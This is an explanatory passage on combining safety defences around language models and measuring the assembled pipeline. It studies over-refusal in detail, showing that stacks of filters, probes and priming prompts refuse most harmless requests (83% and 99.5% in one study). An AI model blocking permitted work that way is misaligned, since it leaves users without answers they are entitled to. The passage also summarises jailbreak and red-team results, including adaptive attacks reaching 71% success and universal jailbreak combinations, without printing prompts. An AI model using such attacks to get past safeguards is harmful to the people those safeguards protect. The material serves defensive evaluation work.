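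The experiments used more than 1,000 models trained on three image datasets, with training repeated ten times for each pair of methods. Several pairs conflicted, meaning that combining the two methods worsened at least one measure by more than a set limit, for example 10 percentage points for accuracy or 30 for watermark recognition.

In some cases the two methods require opposite behaviour from the model. One type of watermark makes the model memorise 100 unusual images so that the owner can recognise a stolen copy, but differentially private training suppresses that kind of memorisation. When the two were combined, watermark recognition fell significantly on all three datasets, and Szyller and Asokan found no settings that preserved both protections.

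*Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (2024) proposes a way to predict conflicts between defences from how they work. One criterion is whether the first defence relies on a weakness that the second removes. Some watermarks, for example, depend on the model learning from planted examples, so they conflict with a later defence against poisoned training data.

For language models, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses at Odds*, trained two defences into the same model in sequence and measured whether the second weakened the first. They used six defences, two each for safety (avoiding harmful answers), privacy (forgetting selected training data) and fairness (reducing stereotypes). There are 24 ordered pairs with different aims. Meng and colleagues tested each on six models with about 1 to 8 billion parameters, for a total of 144 combinations. They calculated how much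 of the first defence's benefit the second one undid:

regression rate = (risk after both defences − risk after the first) / (risk before either − risk after the first)

All three terms refer to the risk that the first defence was meant to reduce. A regression rate of 0 means the protection is intact, and a rate of 1 means it is completely gone.

On Gemma-2-2B, for example, training on pairs of safe and unsafe answers lowered the safety risk score from 0.569 to 0.405. A privacy defence, which trained the model to forget selected data, then raised the score to 0.519, undoing 70% of the improvement. When the two were applied in the opposite order, the privacy defence lost none of its effect.

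The last column of the table comes from the published risk scores:

| First defence | Combinations | Second defence weakened the first | Undid more than a tenth of its benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 48 | 30 | 20 |
| Safety | 48 | 18 | 10 |
| Privacy | 48 | 9 | 1 |
| Total | 144 | 57 | 31 |

In the other 87 combinations, the first defence's protection stayed the same or improved. Szyller and Asokan had assumed that a protection never works better in combination than alone, but these results show that this is not true for language models.

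The total of 57 is, by itself, weak evidence that adding a second defence raises risk, because it includes any increase, however small, and each combination comes from a single training run. If the second defence had no effect, random variation would produce an increase about half the time, and only 40% of the combinations showed one.

The size and pattern of the increases are more convincing. The worst combination undid about 80% of the first defence's benefit. When adversarial training for safety followed a fairness defence, the fairness risk rose in all 12 cases, which would happen by chance only once in 4,096 times. This pattern was noticed only after the results were in, but *Amulet* (2025), which describes a software library for testing such interactions, also warns that adversarial training can increase privacy and fairness risks. A general loss of ability probably doesn't explain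 the increases, because most models scored within a few points of the original on MMLU, a broad knowledge test.

A deployer who retrains the target model to remove someone's data could therefore weaken its safety training without changing any of the filters. Meng and colleagues did not test models with filters around them, so it is unclear how much of the lost protection the filters would make up for.

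To examine how the conflicts arise, Meng and colleagues compared the changes that each defence made to the model's activations in 11 selected combinations. The second defence shifted the activations in the opposite direction to the first in all eight combinations where the earlier protection weakened, and in the same direction in the other three. They then repeated the second round of training for six conflicting combinations, with a penalty for opposing shifts. The regression rate fell to zero or below in all six, and the second defence kept at least 96.9% of its benefit.

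## How do refusals of harmless requests add up?

When each defence in a pipeline can block a request on its own, one mistaken block is enough to refuse a harmless request. Adding another such defence can therefore never lower the pipeline's false-refusal rate, and usually raises it.

### The arithmetic of vetoes

If two members refuse shares f₁ and f₂ of harmless requests, the stack refuses f₁ + f₂ minus the share that both refuse, which would otherwise count twice. For n members:

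largest of the n rates ≤ stack's false-refusal rate ≤ f₁ + … + fₙ

The stack's refusal rate is at the lower limit if the member with the highest rate refuses every harmless request that the others refuse, and at the upper limit if no two members refuse the same one. If the members refuse independently, the stack's rate is 1 − (1 − f₁) × … × (1 − fₙ).

If seven members each refuse 1% of harmless requests, together they refuse between 1% and 7% of them, and 6.8% if their refusals are independent. This is close to the worst case because, at such low rates, independent members rarely refuse the same request.

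Overlap between members has opposite effects on attacks and on harmless requests. Suppose two members each miss 10% of attacks and each refuse 10% of harmless requests, with the same correlation in both cases:

| Correlation (phi) | Attacks that get past both | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 14.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

An attack gets through if both defences miss it, but if both refuse the same harmless request, the user loses only one answer, as they would with either defence alone.

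In the first version of their study, Alotaibi and colleagues argue that no configuration escapes this trade-off, because defences whose errors are independent make a stack stronger but also make its refusals of harmless requests accumulate fastest. That is true if the defences' errors are as correlated on attacks as on harmless requests, but the two correlations can differ. Ideal defences would miss different attacks and wrongly refuse the same harmless requests.

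### Sharing one refusal budget

If seven independent defences are to refuse 1% of harmless requests between them, each can refuse only about 0.14%, so each needs a looser threshold and misses more attacks.

An invented detector shows how much this can matter. Suppose its scores follow a bell curve for harmless requests, and the same curve three standard deviations higher for attacks. With a threshold that refuses 1% of harmless requests, it misses 25% of attacks. At 0.14%, it misses 49%. Seven such detectors with a combined budget of 1% would miss these shares of a fixed list of attacks:

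| | Refusals independent (0.14% each) | Refusals identical (1% each) |
|---|---|---|
| Misses independent | 0.7% | 0.006% |
| Misses identical | 49% | 25% |

Depending on the overlap, the stack can perform far better than one detector given the whole budget, or only about half as well. Karne's monitors were closer to the worse case, since no pair with a combined budget of 1% beat the best single monitor.

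Comparing a stack with a single defence at different refusal rates can make the stack look better simply because it refuses more harmless requests. Suppose the seven detectors each keep their 1% threshold, and together they refuse 6.8% of harmless requests and miss 15% of attacks. The single detector misses 25% of attacks at its lower refusal rate, but it would miss only about 7% if it could also refuse 6.8% of harmless requests.

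Small refusal budgets are also hard to set. A threshold that refuses 0.14% of harmless requests would refuse only about one of the 805 that Alotaibi and colleagues used. Basing the threshold on even ten refused requests would take a collection of about 7,000.

### What the seven-member stack refused

In the revised study, Alotaibi and colleagues ran two sets of harmless requests through Vicuna-7B, first with each defence alone and then with the whole stack. The sets were JailbreakBench's 100 harmless requests and 400 requests from OR-Bench, a benchmark designed to provoke unnecessary refusals.

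| | JailbreakBench | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 8% | 16% |
| Likelihood filter | 8% | 16% |
| Token-anomaly statistic | 8% | 16% |
| Early-layer probe | 15% | 17% |
| Perturbation aggregator | 20% | 31% |
| Guard model | 26% | 35% |
| Middle-layer probe | 26% | 25% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 39% | 86% |
| Refused by at least one member | 60% | 90% |
| Prediction if members were independent | 81% | 97% |
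| Assembled stack | 83% | 99.5% |

The target model alone refuses 8% of the harmless JailbreakBench requests. The two text filters add nothing to that rate, the priming prompt adds 31 percentage points, the guard model adds 18, and the whole stack adds 75.

A probe adds fewer refusals when it blocks requests that the target model would refuse anyway. The middle-layer probe blocks 26 harmless requests, but Vicuna-7B would refuse eight of them without it, so users lose 18 answers. The early-layer probe blocks only seven, all of which Vicuna-7B would have answered.

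The target model's refusals also distort the comparison with independence. The 81% expected under independence treats the target model's eight refusals as if each of the seven members had made them separately. Counting them once, and assuming independence only for the refusals that each member adds, gives about 68%. Alotaibi and colleagues infer from the gap between 60% and 81% that the members tend to refuse the same requests, but most of that gap comes from the target model's own refusals.

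Their first version, which used different thresholds, gave a similar result. The average phi between members' refusals was 0.573 over all 21 pairs. When they excluded the eight requests that the target model refused by itself, only ten pairs still had refusals to compare, and those pairs averaged 0.056.

### Requests that no member refused

The assembled stack refused all 60 requests that at least one member had refused, and another 23 that none had. Vetoes alone cannot produce those 23 refusals, because a veto-only stack refuses only what some member refuses.

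Alotaibi and colleagues attribute the extra refusals to the priming prompt and the aggregator, both of which change what the target model generates. The model might answer a harmless request when only one of them is used but refuse it when both are.

The evidence fits this explanation. The text filters and probes classify the original request, so their results should be the same in the stack as alone. The guard model also checks answers, which do change in the stack, but it cannot be the main cause, because without it the stack still refused 82% of harmless requests, 26 points more than the combined refusals of its six defences. A direct test would run the harmless requests through a stack of only the priming prompt and the aggregator.

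All three runs gave the same result, but the repeats add no evidence because they used the same harmless requests and defences. With 100 requests, the 95% interval for the stack's rate is 74% to 89%.

### The guard model alone

The guard model alone refuses 26% of the harmless JailbreakBench requests. The other six members add 57 percentage points of false refusals, but they improve security against the fluent search by too little to measure.

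Even this comparison favours the stack, because the two systems refuse at very different rates. Alotaibi and colleagues used the guard's plain verdict, with no adjustable threshold. Karne set one for the same guard, Llama Guard 3, which shows that a tester could make the guard stricter until it also refused 83%. The guard would then block at least as many attacks on a fixed list as it does now, and probably more.

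A deployer would reduce refusals very little by removing the guard, even though it is one of the strictest members of the stack. The false-refusal rate falls by only one point, from 83% to 82%, because the rest of the stack would also refuse almost all the requests that the guard refuses. Removing the guard also raises attack success to 57%.

Another way to reduce refusals is to block a request only when several members object. In their first version, Alotaibi and colleagues calculated the effect of this rule from the members' separate results:

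| Members that must object | Attack success | False-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1% | 52% |
| Two | 19% | 30% |
| Three | 43% | 11% |
| Four | 59% | 8% |
| Guard model alone | 1% | 26% |

Requiring two objections is worse on both measures than using the guard alone. The guard is often the only member that detects an attack, and under this rule one objection is not enough to block it. The figures combine attacks and refusals that were measured separately, so an assembled system could do better or worse.

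These rates don't predict how often ordinary users would be refused, because JailbreakBench's harmless requests share subjects with its harmful ones and OR-Bench over-represents requests that look suspicious. Rates can also vary widely within one benchmark. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), which develops guardrails for encrypted requests, a version of Llama Guard rejected 2.2% of 1,000 OR-Bench prompts. In the seven-member study, the guard added 19 percentage points to the target model's own refusal rate on OR-Bench. Differences in the guard's version, the sample of prompts and the checking of answers may all contribute to this gap.

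With no defence, Llama-2-7b-chat refused 50% of the JailbreakBench requests and 88% of those from OR-Bench. Its results cannot provide a second test of how refusals combine, because the refusal rate with all seven members, the members' combined refusal rate and the independence prediction were all 100% on both sets.

### Why thresholds do not carry over

The middle-layer probe was set to block about 1% of general instructions, but it blocked 26% of JailbreakBench's harmless requests because they scored higher. Harmless requests that share a subject with harmful ones have scores closer to those of harmful requests than everyday instructions do.

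A moderate shift in scores can cause a large change in refusals. If scores follow a bell curve, a threshold that 1% of requests exceed is 2.3 standard deviations above the average. Raising every score by 1.7 standard deviations puts 26% of requests over it.

A probe's score can also depend on the kind of text, whether or not it is harmful. When Alotaibi and colleagues compared random pairs of harmful and harmless JailbreakBench requests, the early-layer probe scored the harmful one higher 64% of the time. It was better at telling apart two collections of harmless requests, scoring the request from the same collection higher in 87% of pairs. They conclude that it mostly detects topic. The middle-layer probe's figures were 93% and 79%, so it does detect harm, but its scores also depend on where the harmless requests come from.

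The choice of requests used to set a probe's threshold can therefore use up the allowed false refusals without improving security. Alotaibi and colleagues reset the middle-layer probe's threshold using instructions from outside the benchmark instead of the benchmark's own requests. The false-refusal rate with the probe in place rose from 8%, all of which came from the target model, to 26%. The fluent attack succeeded on 68% of behaviours before the change and 70% after it.

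Stacking defences makes the problem worse, because each defence's refusal rate can shift by a different amount between collections of requests. If seven defences have thresholds set so that each refuses 0.14% of one collection, the stack may meet a 1% budget there but greatly exceed it on another. The defences that account for most of the refusals may also change. For example, the priming prompt refuses far more requests than the middle-layer probe on OR-Bench, but the difference is only 13 points on JailbreakBench.

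### Costs beyond refusals

In *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the side effects of 11 defences on six small open-weight models. They tested each defence alone, so the results show each one's side effects but not how those effects add up when defences are combined.

The study used ordinary questions from the Open Assistant dataset and questions from XSTest, which includes both unsafe questions and safe ones that contain alarming words. GPT-4o-mini classified each answer as compliance, full refusal or partial refusal. The table gives the range of full refusal rates across the six models for four of the defences. It leaves out partial refusals because the published figures for them seem to use different definitions for different models, and on one model full and partial refusals add up to 111%.

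| Defence | Ordinary questions refused | Safe XSTest questions refused | Unsafe questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2–3% | 0–8% | 8–32% |
| Perplexity filter | 43–45% | 12–20% | 7–28% |
| Self-Defend (the model first checks the request for harm) | 4–68% | 17–81% | 0–9% |
| SmoothLLM (a perturb-and-vote wrapper) | 2–5% | 2–15% | 7–28% |
| Self-Paraphrase (the model first rewords the request) | 2–7% | 1–7% | 19–32% |

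Self-Defend prevented more unsafe answers than the other defences, but how often it refused ordinary questions depended heavily on the target model. It refused 4% of them when protecting Llama-3.1-8B and 68% when protecting Mistral-7B, so a deployer cannot predict its refusal rate from results on another model.

The perplexity filter refused over 40% of ordinary questions on every model. A veto-only stack refuses whatever any of its filters refuses, so any such stack that included this filter at this setting would refuse at least as many. Yet Zhang and colleagues recommend perplexity filters as often the safest default for general-purpose assistants, because they hardly affected scores on tests of mathematics, law and health. The results probably differ because exam questions are regular prose, while chat messages are often short or irregular and so score as improbable. If so, the test scores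 show only that the filter tolerates exam questions. The recommendation is hard to defend for an assistant that people chat with, especially as the filter barely reduced the number of unsafe answers in this test.

Other defences caused few refusals in conversation but large losses elsewhere. Llama Guard, when placed around Llama-3.1-8B, raised refusals of ordinary questions only from 1.6% to 2.8%. Mathematics scores stayed at 48%, but health scores fell from 53% to 15% and law scores from 31% to 9%. A defence can also make a model's answers worse without making it refuse. PriorityGoal, a prompt that tells the model to put safety before helpfulness, cut the same model's score on school mathematics problems from 81% to 8%, although Zhang and colleagues did not separate wrong answers from refusals.

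Computation adds up differently from refusals. A check that runs once adds a roughly fixed amount of work, whereas a perturb-and-vote wrapper multiplies the target model's work by the number of copies of the prompt. SmoothLLM increased Llama-3.1-8B's output from 504 to 3,016 tokens (pieces of text) per question and took six times as long. A long safety prompt adds more work behind such a wrapper because the model must process it with every copy.

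### Tuning the settings together

If the right threshold for one defence depends on the others, a deployer should choose all the settings together. Abdulkadir (2025) tried this in *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, using Mistral-7B-Instruct with four optional safety instructions and a content filter with three settings. Abdulkadir tested each of the 2⁴ × 3 = 48 configurations on 50 requests for malicious code, 50 jailbreak prompts and 50 harmless requests.

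Abdulkadir tested every configuration, then used Optuna, a program that uses earlier results to choose which settings to try next. Optuna ran 24 trials with ten prompts of each type, and Abdulkadir retested the best five configurations on the full sets. The top configuration matched or slightly outperformed the best one from the exhaustive search, in about an eighth of the time. The Optuna search used a tenth as many prompts as the exhaustive search, or about a fifth including the retests.

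The study's method suits the problem because it tests whole configurations instead of adding up separate figures. But its results are of little help in measuring false refusals. For harmless requests, the study measures the share of final answers that a classifier labels harmful, and the same classifier is the content filter. This share can fall when the filter replaces a harmless answer with a refusal. It fell from 42% with no defences to 22% with the "mild" filter, and some of that apparent improvement may come from the filter refusing harmless requests.

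The attack figures have a related problem. The jailbreak success rate was 90% with the mild filter, even though that filter replaces every answer the classifier scores at 0.5 or more. If the grading used the same cut-off, those successes must be stock refusals that the classifier labelled harmful, perhaps because it reads the request along with the answer. The "strict" setting is also more lenient than the mild one, because it replaces only answers that score 0.8 or more.

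With 50 prompts of each type, a measured rate near 40% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Published success rates on malicious code ranged from 38% to 60%. Chance could explain much of the difference between configurations, and the best of the 48 will tend to look better than it is. Abdulkadir presents the study as a small proof of concept and acknowledges the small samples and the classifier's double role.

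Optuna minimised a weighted score, with 80% of the weight on the two kinds of attack and 10% each on harmless requests and speed. Even with a proper count of refusals, this score would let a slight drop in successful attacks offset many false refusals. A deployer with a limit on false refusals would instead reject every configuration that exceeded it, then choose the remaining one with the lowest attack success.

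## How should an assembled pipeline be measured?

To find out how well a pipeline works, a tester has to build it, attack it and send harmless requests through it. The tester first fixes the configuration and tests the target model without defences, then tests the assembled pipeline, and then tests it again with some defences removed. The tester repeats this work whenever something changes.

### Fixing the configuration

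A measurement describes one configuration, so the tester records the version of the target model, the system prompt, and the defences, with their order and thresholds. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a June 2026 technical report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, recommends assessing each major deployment separately, because developers may offer the same model with different safeguards to different customers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra can also refuse more requests from users whom OpenAI has flagged as potentially high risk, so a test from an ordinary account would not measure what those users encounter.

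The tester should set the thresholds with all the defences running, so that the whole stack stays within the refusal budget. The harmless requests used in this step should not be reused in later tests. If the tester adjusts the thresholds after seeing which attacks got through, the stack will be fitted to those attacks and will probably do worse against new ones.

It also helps to write down the planned comparisons in advance and report any departures, so that readers can allow for them. Alotaibi and Ahmed did this for the seven-member study and reported two departures. They added one pair of defences after the pair they first chose proved unmeasurable, and their final claim about refusals is broader than the hypothesis they registered.

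### Testing the target model alone

Next, the tester runs the undefended target model as a control on both the attacks and the harmless requests. Without this control, the tester would credit the stack with stopping attacks that would have failed anyway and blame it for the target model's own refusals.

The control also shows whether the experiment can produce a useful result. Without the defences, the attack must sometimes succeed and the target model must answer some harmless requests, or the experiment can't show whether the defences stop attacks or cause more refusals. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that two runs that take little compute are enough to check both conditions. On Llama-2-7b-chat, where attacks rarely succeeded and the model refused at least half of the harmless requests, four of their comparisons were uninformative.

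Developers of strongly safety-trained models are likely to have this problem. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) offers one solution. It presents a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a set level, for an imaginary AI assistant. The baseline is a version of the assistant that its developer trained to answer every request, so refusal training counts as one of the safeguards under test. A developer could also put the deployed filters around that version, which would give the filters many more harmful answers to catch. But this stack would differ from the deployed one, because the two models answer differently.

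### Attacking the assembled stack

The main security test is an attack on the whole stack by adversaries who optimise against it. Fixed attacks are not enough. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline that let through 0% of attacks from existing methods but 71% from a method adapted to it.

One adaptive adversary is not enough either. In the seven-member study, the guard model let through 3% of one adversary's attempts and 19% of another's. The tester should therefore use several adversaries that generate prompts in different ways. The tester should report each result separately and also count the behaviours on which at least one adversary succeeded, because a real attacker can choose between methods. Each attack also needs at least three runs with independent random numbers, because on Llama-2-7b-chat a third run overturned a conclusion the first two had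 supported.

The attack on the whole pipeline should get at least as large a search budget as the attacks on its individual defences. Otherwise the pipeline may look stronger only because the attacker stopped sooner. Ideally, the tester reports results for a range of budgets, as OpenAI does when it tests Astra against adaptive attackers that converse with the model over several turns. With a budget of n attempts, the model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of them. Unlike a single figure, the resulting curve shows whether a larger budget would still help the attacker.

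Clymer and colleagues measure the attacker's effort in time. In their example, each member of a red team (people the developer pays to get past the safeguards) works through a set of harmful requests. This gives a curve of how many requests that person has fulfilled after a given number of hours. The measure is useful because a stack that eventually fails may still deter an attacker if getting past the safeguards takes longer than using the assistant would save. However, the measure is reliable only if the red team is at least as skilled and motivated as the attackers it represents.

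### What a result of zero means

If an attack succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no success in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still gives this outcome a 5% chance is the 95% upper limit on the success rate:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Attempts without a success | 95% upper limit on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
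| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The true success rate of attacks could still be about 3% if none of 100 attempts succeeds, and about 1% if none of 300 does. A deployer who expects thousands of attacks would need a much larger test to rule out dozens of successes.

Repeated runs on the same behaviours provide less information than the same number of independent attempts. The seven-member stack on Llama-2-7b-chat admitted none of 300 attempts, which consisted of three runs on each of 100 behaviours. If the result depended entirely on the behaviour, the second and third runs would add nothing, and the upper limit on the admission rate would be 3%. If the runs were correlated at 0.304, the average for undefended runs on that model, the 300 attempts would be equivalent to about 187 independent ones (300/(1 + 2 × 0.304)), and the limit would be 1.6%. To lower the limit, a tester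 should add new behaviours instead of more runs.

The limit also applies only to the adversary in the test. It accounts for chance in which behaviours were chosen, but not for a better attack, and the jump from 0% to 71% in McKenzie and colleagues' experiment is far larger than any sampling error in the table. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore describe their zero as meaning that no successful attack was found within the stated search budget.

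### Errors in grading

Grading errors can affect some defences more than others. In the seven-member study, the grader gave different labels in 4.7% of repeated calls. Its missing labels could also have hidden 7 to 9 points of attack success for most members, but none for the guard model. Of the 240 missing labels, 197 came from the fluent search, and a second grader from a different developer judged 152 of those unlabelled answers harmful. The guard model had no missing labels under that search because it blocked almost everything before there was an answer to grade.

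To limit these errors, Alotaibi and Ahmed graded each distinct answer five times and applied the majority label wherever the same text occurred. An author also checked 618 answers by hand. Where the five labels were split, the author agreed with the majority 56% of the time, which is no better than chance. In a random sample of answers with unanimous labels, the author agreed with 79%.

The author labelled 494 of the 618 answers harmful, while the automatic graders labelled 402 harmful. When the author later relabelled 124 answers, 93% of the labels stayed the same. Using the author's labels where they were available raised attack success by up to 6 points per defence. These figures do not give the error rate for all the answers, because only one person checked the sample and most of it was hard cases. They suggest, however, that the automatic graders missed harmful answers more often than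 they labelled harmless ones harmful.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports the same tendency in a comparison of automatic grades with human labels on 600 answers. The grading system missed 23.6% of the harmful answers and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the others.

For a very strong pipeline, wrongly flagged answers can be a bigger problem than missed successes. If 300 attacks all failed but each produced an answer to grade, a grader that wrongly flags 2.3% of failed attacks would count about seven as successes. The number would be lower in practice, because requests blocked by a filter need no grading, and a person can check these few flagged answers. Missed successes are harder to correct because finding them means reading the unflagged answers too. If the grader misses 23.6% of successes, 300 attempts with nothing flagged are compatible with a true success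 rate as high as about 1.3%, rather than 1%.

### Testing harmless requests

The tester also sends harmless requests through the assembled stack, at the same thresholds, and counts how many get no answer. The tester needs at least two sets of requests, because a threshold that causes few refusals on one set may cause many more on another. The first set should resemble the deployer's ordinary traffic, to show what most users will experience. The second should contain harmless requests about sensitive subjects, which filters are more likely to mistake for harmful ones.

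A benchmark of 100 harmless requests is too small to check a strict limit on refusals, since a stack that refused none of them could still have a true refusal rate of 3%. If a stack refuses 10 of 1,000 requests, the 95% interval runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%, so the deployer still cannot be confident of meeting a 1% limit. Testing thousands of harmless requests is practical because it doesn't require searching for attacks.

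The tester should record which part of the stack refused each request. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) reports tests of 16 combinations of a model and the software that lets it act as an agent, using disguised biological threats and routine research requests. The providers' filters blocked so many requests that only a fraction reached the agents, which refused a substantial share of those. The models also failed to recognise many of the disguised threats. For such systems, a low attack success rate or a high refusal rate would be misleading by itself.

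Attack success and false refusals belong in the same table or chart. OpenAI's chart for Astra, for example, plots how safely the model handles harmful requests against how helpful it is on legitimate ones. To compare two stacks, the tester should adjust their thresholds until the false-refusal rates match, then run a new search for attacks on each.

### Removing members one at a time

Testing the full pipeline does not show which defences are worth keeping. To measure what one defence contributes, the tester removes it, resets the remaining defences' thresholds to use the same refusal budget, and repeats the attacks. If removing either one of two similar defences alone changes nothing, the tester should also remove both together, in case each is a backup for the other.

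Testing the full stack and each stack with one member missing need not take many more searches than testing members separately. In the seven-member study, the fluent searches against the seven members and the undefended model made eight sets and took 1.73 million candidate evaluations. Searches against the undefended model, the full stack and the seven stacks with one member missing would make nine sets, or about 1.95 million evaluations at the same budget per set. Each evaluation would take more compute, however, because most of the members would run each time.

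A developer who cannot run the full set could start with the members that cause the most false refusals, such as the refusal-priming prompt in the seven-member stack.

### Repeating the test after a change

A new target model, threshold or defence makes a different stack, and developers change their stacks often. OpenAI says that for GPT-5.6 it added classifiers that read the model's activations, and that for Astra it then concentrated on the model's own robustness. Both stacks have model refusals, classifiers and offline detection, but a result for one does not carry over to the other.

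An update can also improve one kind of protection without improving the rest. Timm and colleagues tested attack combinations chosen by an expert. On biological requests, they found ten that worked reliably against Grok 4.3 and none that did against its successor, Grok 4.5. On chemical, radiological and nuclear, explosive and cyber requests, they found at least as many that worked reliably against Grok 4.5 as against Grok 4.3.

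OpenAI tested Astra with jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and with new automated red-teaming. Rerunning the old jailbreaks can show whether a change has undone an earlier fix, but only a new search can find weaknesses that the change introduced.

A developer may be unable to repeat the whole protocol after every change. The imaginary developer in Clymer and colleagues' safety case retrains the assistant and its classifiers every 24 hours to fix newly discovered jailbreaks. The red team keeps attacking after release, and the developer must respond before the estimated risk reaches the agreed limit. A developer on that schedule could run the old jailbreaks and a sample of harmless requests after each update, and run the full set of attacks only after larger changes.

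### What developers and institutes publish

Many published robustness figures describe the target model instead of the whole pipeline. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests of Astra on the main model without its production safeguards, and the system card states that these tests measure only one layer. The card's tests on difficult requests from real conversations also leave out system-level safeguards. Before Astra's release, the nonprofit SecureBio evaluated two configurations with safeguards in place, but the scores in OpenAI's summary of that work concern the model's biological capabilities.

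When the prompts are fixed and the other defences can only block, testing the model alone gives a conservative estimate of the pipeline's security but little information about its false refusals. OpenAI states that its production safeguards make jailbreaks much harder, but its jailbreak tests do not measure by how much.

According to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, today's evaluations focus largely on safeguards in the model and do not cover everything around it, such as access controls and monitoring after release. The report recommends publishing false positive rates on harmless prompts alongside robustness results.

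Outside testers often have the opposite limitation, because they can reach only the deployed system. Timm and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI tested models from four developers through the developers' public APIs in June and July 2026, so their requests were subject to whatever safeguards each developer had in place. They tried 1,500 combinations of known jailbreak techniques and called a combination universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five subject areas.

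Of 1,000 random combinations, 63 were universal against Grok 4.5 and 18 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the other 500, which experts chose, 385 were universal against Grok and 231 against Gemini. None of the 1,500 was universal against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

These results are for whole systems, but a system with no universal jailbreaks can still have been attacked successfully. A combination that worked on half of the requests in every area would not count. The grader's misses make the standard even harder to meet. If it missed 23.6% of successes on every combination, one that always worked would score only 76%. The miss rate must have varied between combinations, because ten passed in biology on Grok 4.3 even though the grader missed a third of the harmful answers in that area. Still, some combinations that truly succeeded more than 75% of the time may have scored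 below the 75% threshold.

Timm and colleagues also left out adaptive attacks because of their cost, and they state that meeting their standard does not guarantee security. The score depends only on the answers, so it does not cover offline detection, which OpenAI counts as one of its layers of defence. A tester with only public access also cannot switch off a classifier to see what it contributes.

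The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out a broader five-step process. Developers state what the safeguards must achieve, describe the planned safeguards, gather evidence that these are sufficient, plan regular reassessments, and then decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. The institute recommends that third parties either gather the evidence or review it. It accepts red-teaming of all the safeguards together or of individual components, so a developer could follow the guidance without attacking the whole pipeline.

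### What component tests can do

In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the AI Security Institute accepts component tests because evaluating all the safeguards at once is often difficult, so developers may have to test some separately and combine the results.

Clymer and colleagues show how to measure an assembled pipeline without multiplying failure rates. In their main test, a red team attacks all the safeguards together except account bans. Constant bans would leave the team less time to look for jailbreaks and make the results more erratic. The developer therefore tells team members when they would have been banned and adds a time penalty, so they still have a reason to avoid bans. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and the developer uses that time to set the penalty.

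This keeps the safeguards that judge requests and answers in one test. The separate result adds to the estimate of the attacker's costs but does not replace a test attack on the whole system. The estimate is only as accurate as the measured cost of replacing an account, and Clymer and colleagues note that experts may have to estimate the effect of illegal methods that a red team cannot use.

Component tests also help with diagnosis, since a developer who knows that a stack failed still has to find out where. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju try to locate failures from outside the stack in *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses* (February 2026). They propose four checkpoints, two for the request and two for the answer. In each pair, one checks literal wording and the other checks intent. They matched 13 attack techniques to these checkpoints and ran 3,312 single-turn tests on GPT-5, Claude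 Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Their main measure gives an attacker partial credit for answers that leak some harmful information. Attackers scored 13% with techniques aimed at the literal check on requests and 72% to 79% with techniques aimed at the two checks on answers. Across all the tests the score was 52.7%, while the ordinary attack success rate was 22.6%, so at least 30 points of the score must come from answers that the ordinary rate counts as failed attacks. A deployer who worries about partial leaks would want both figures, but one system's partial-credit score is not comparable with another's ordinary rate.

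The evidence about individual checkpoints is weaker, because the developers do not publish their systems' exact defences and the four checkpoints are a hypothesis about them. When a technique aimed at the answer checks succeeds, it has also passed the request checks, and the target model has agreed to answer. The high scores could therefore reflect weak answer checks, request checks that miss these techniques, or both. Each score measures how the whole system handles one type of attack. The scores can suggest where a developer should look, but the developer would need the system's internal records to find the fault.

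Developers can use component tests to answer narrower questions about their own stack with more certainty, such as whether a filter has stopped working, a probe blocks too many harmless requests, or a wrapper almost never changes an answer. Alotaibi and Ahmed consider component tests worthwhile for this reason, but advise against combining the results into an estimate for the stack. A component that fails alone may still help in combination, so a developer should try it in at least one assembled stack before discarding it.
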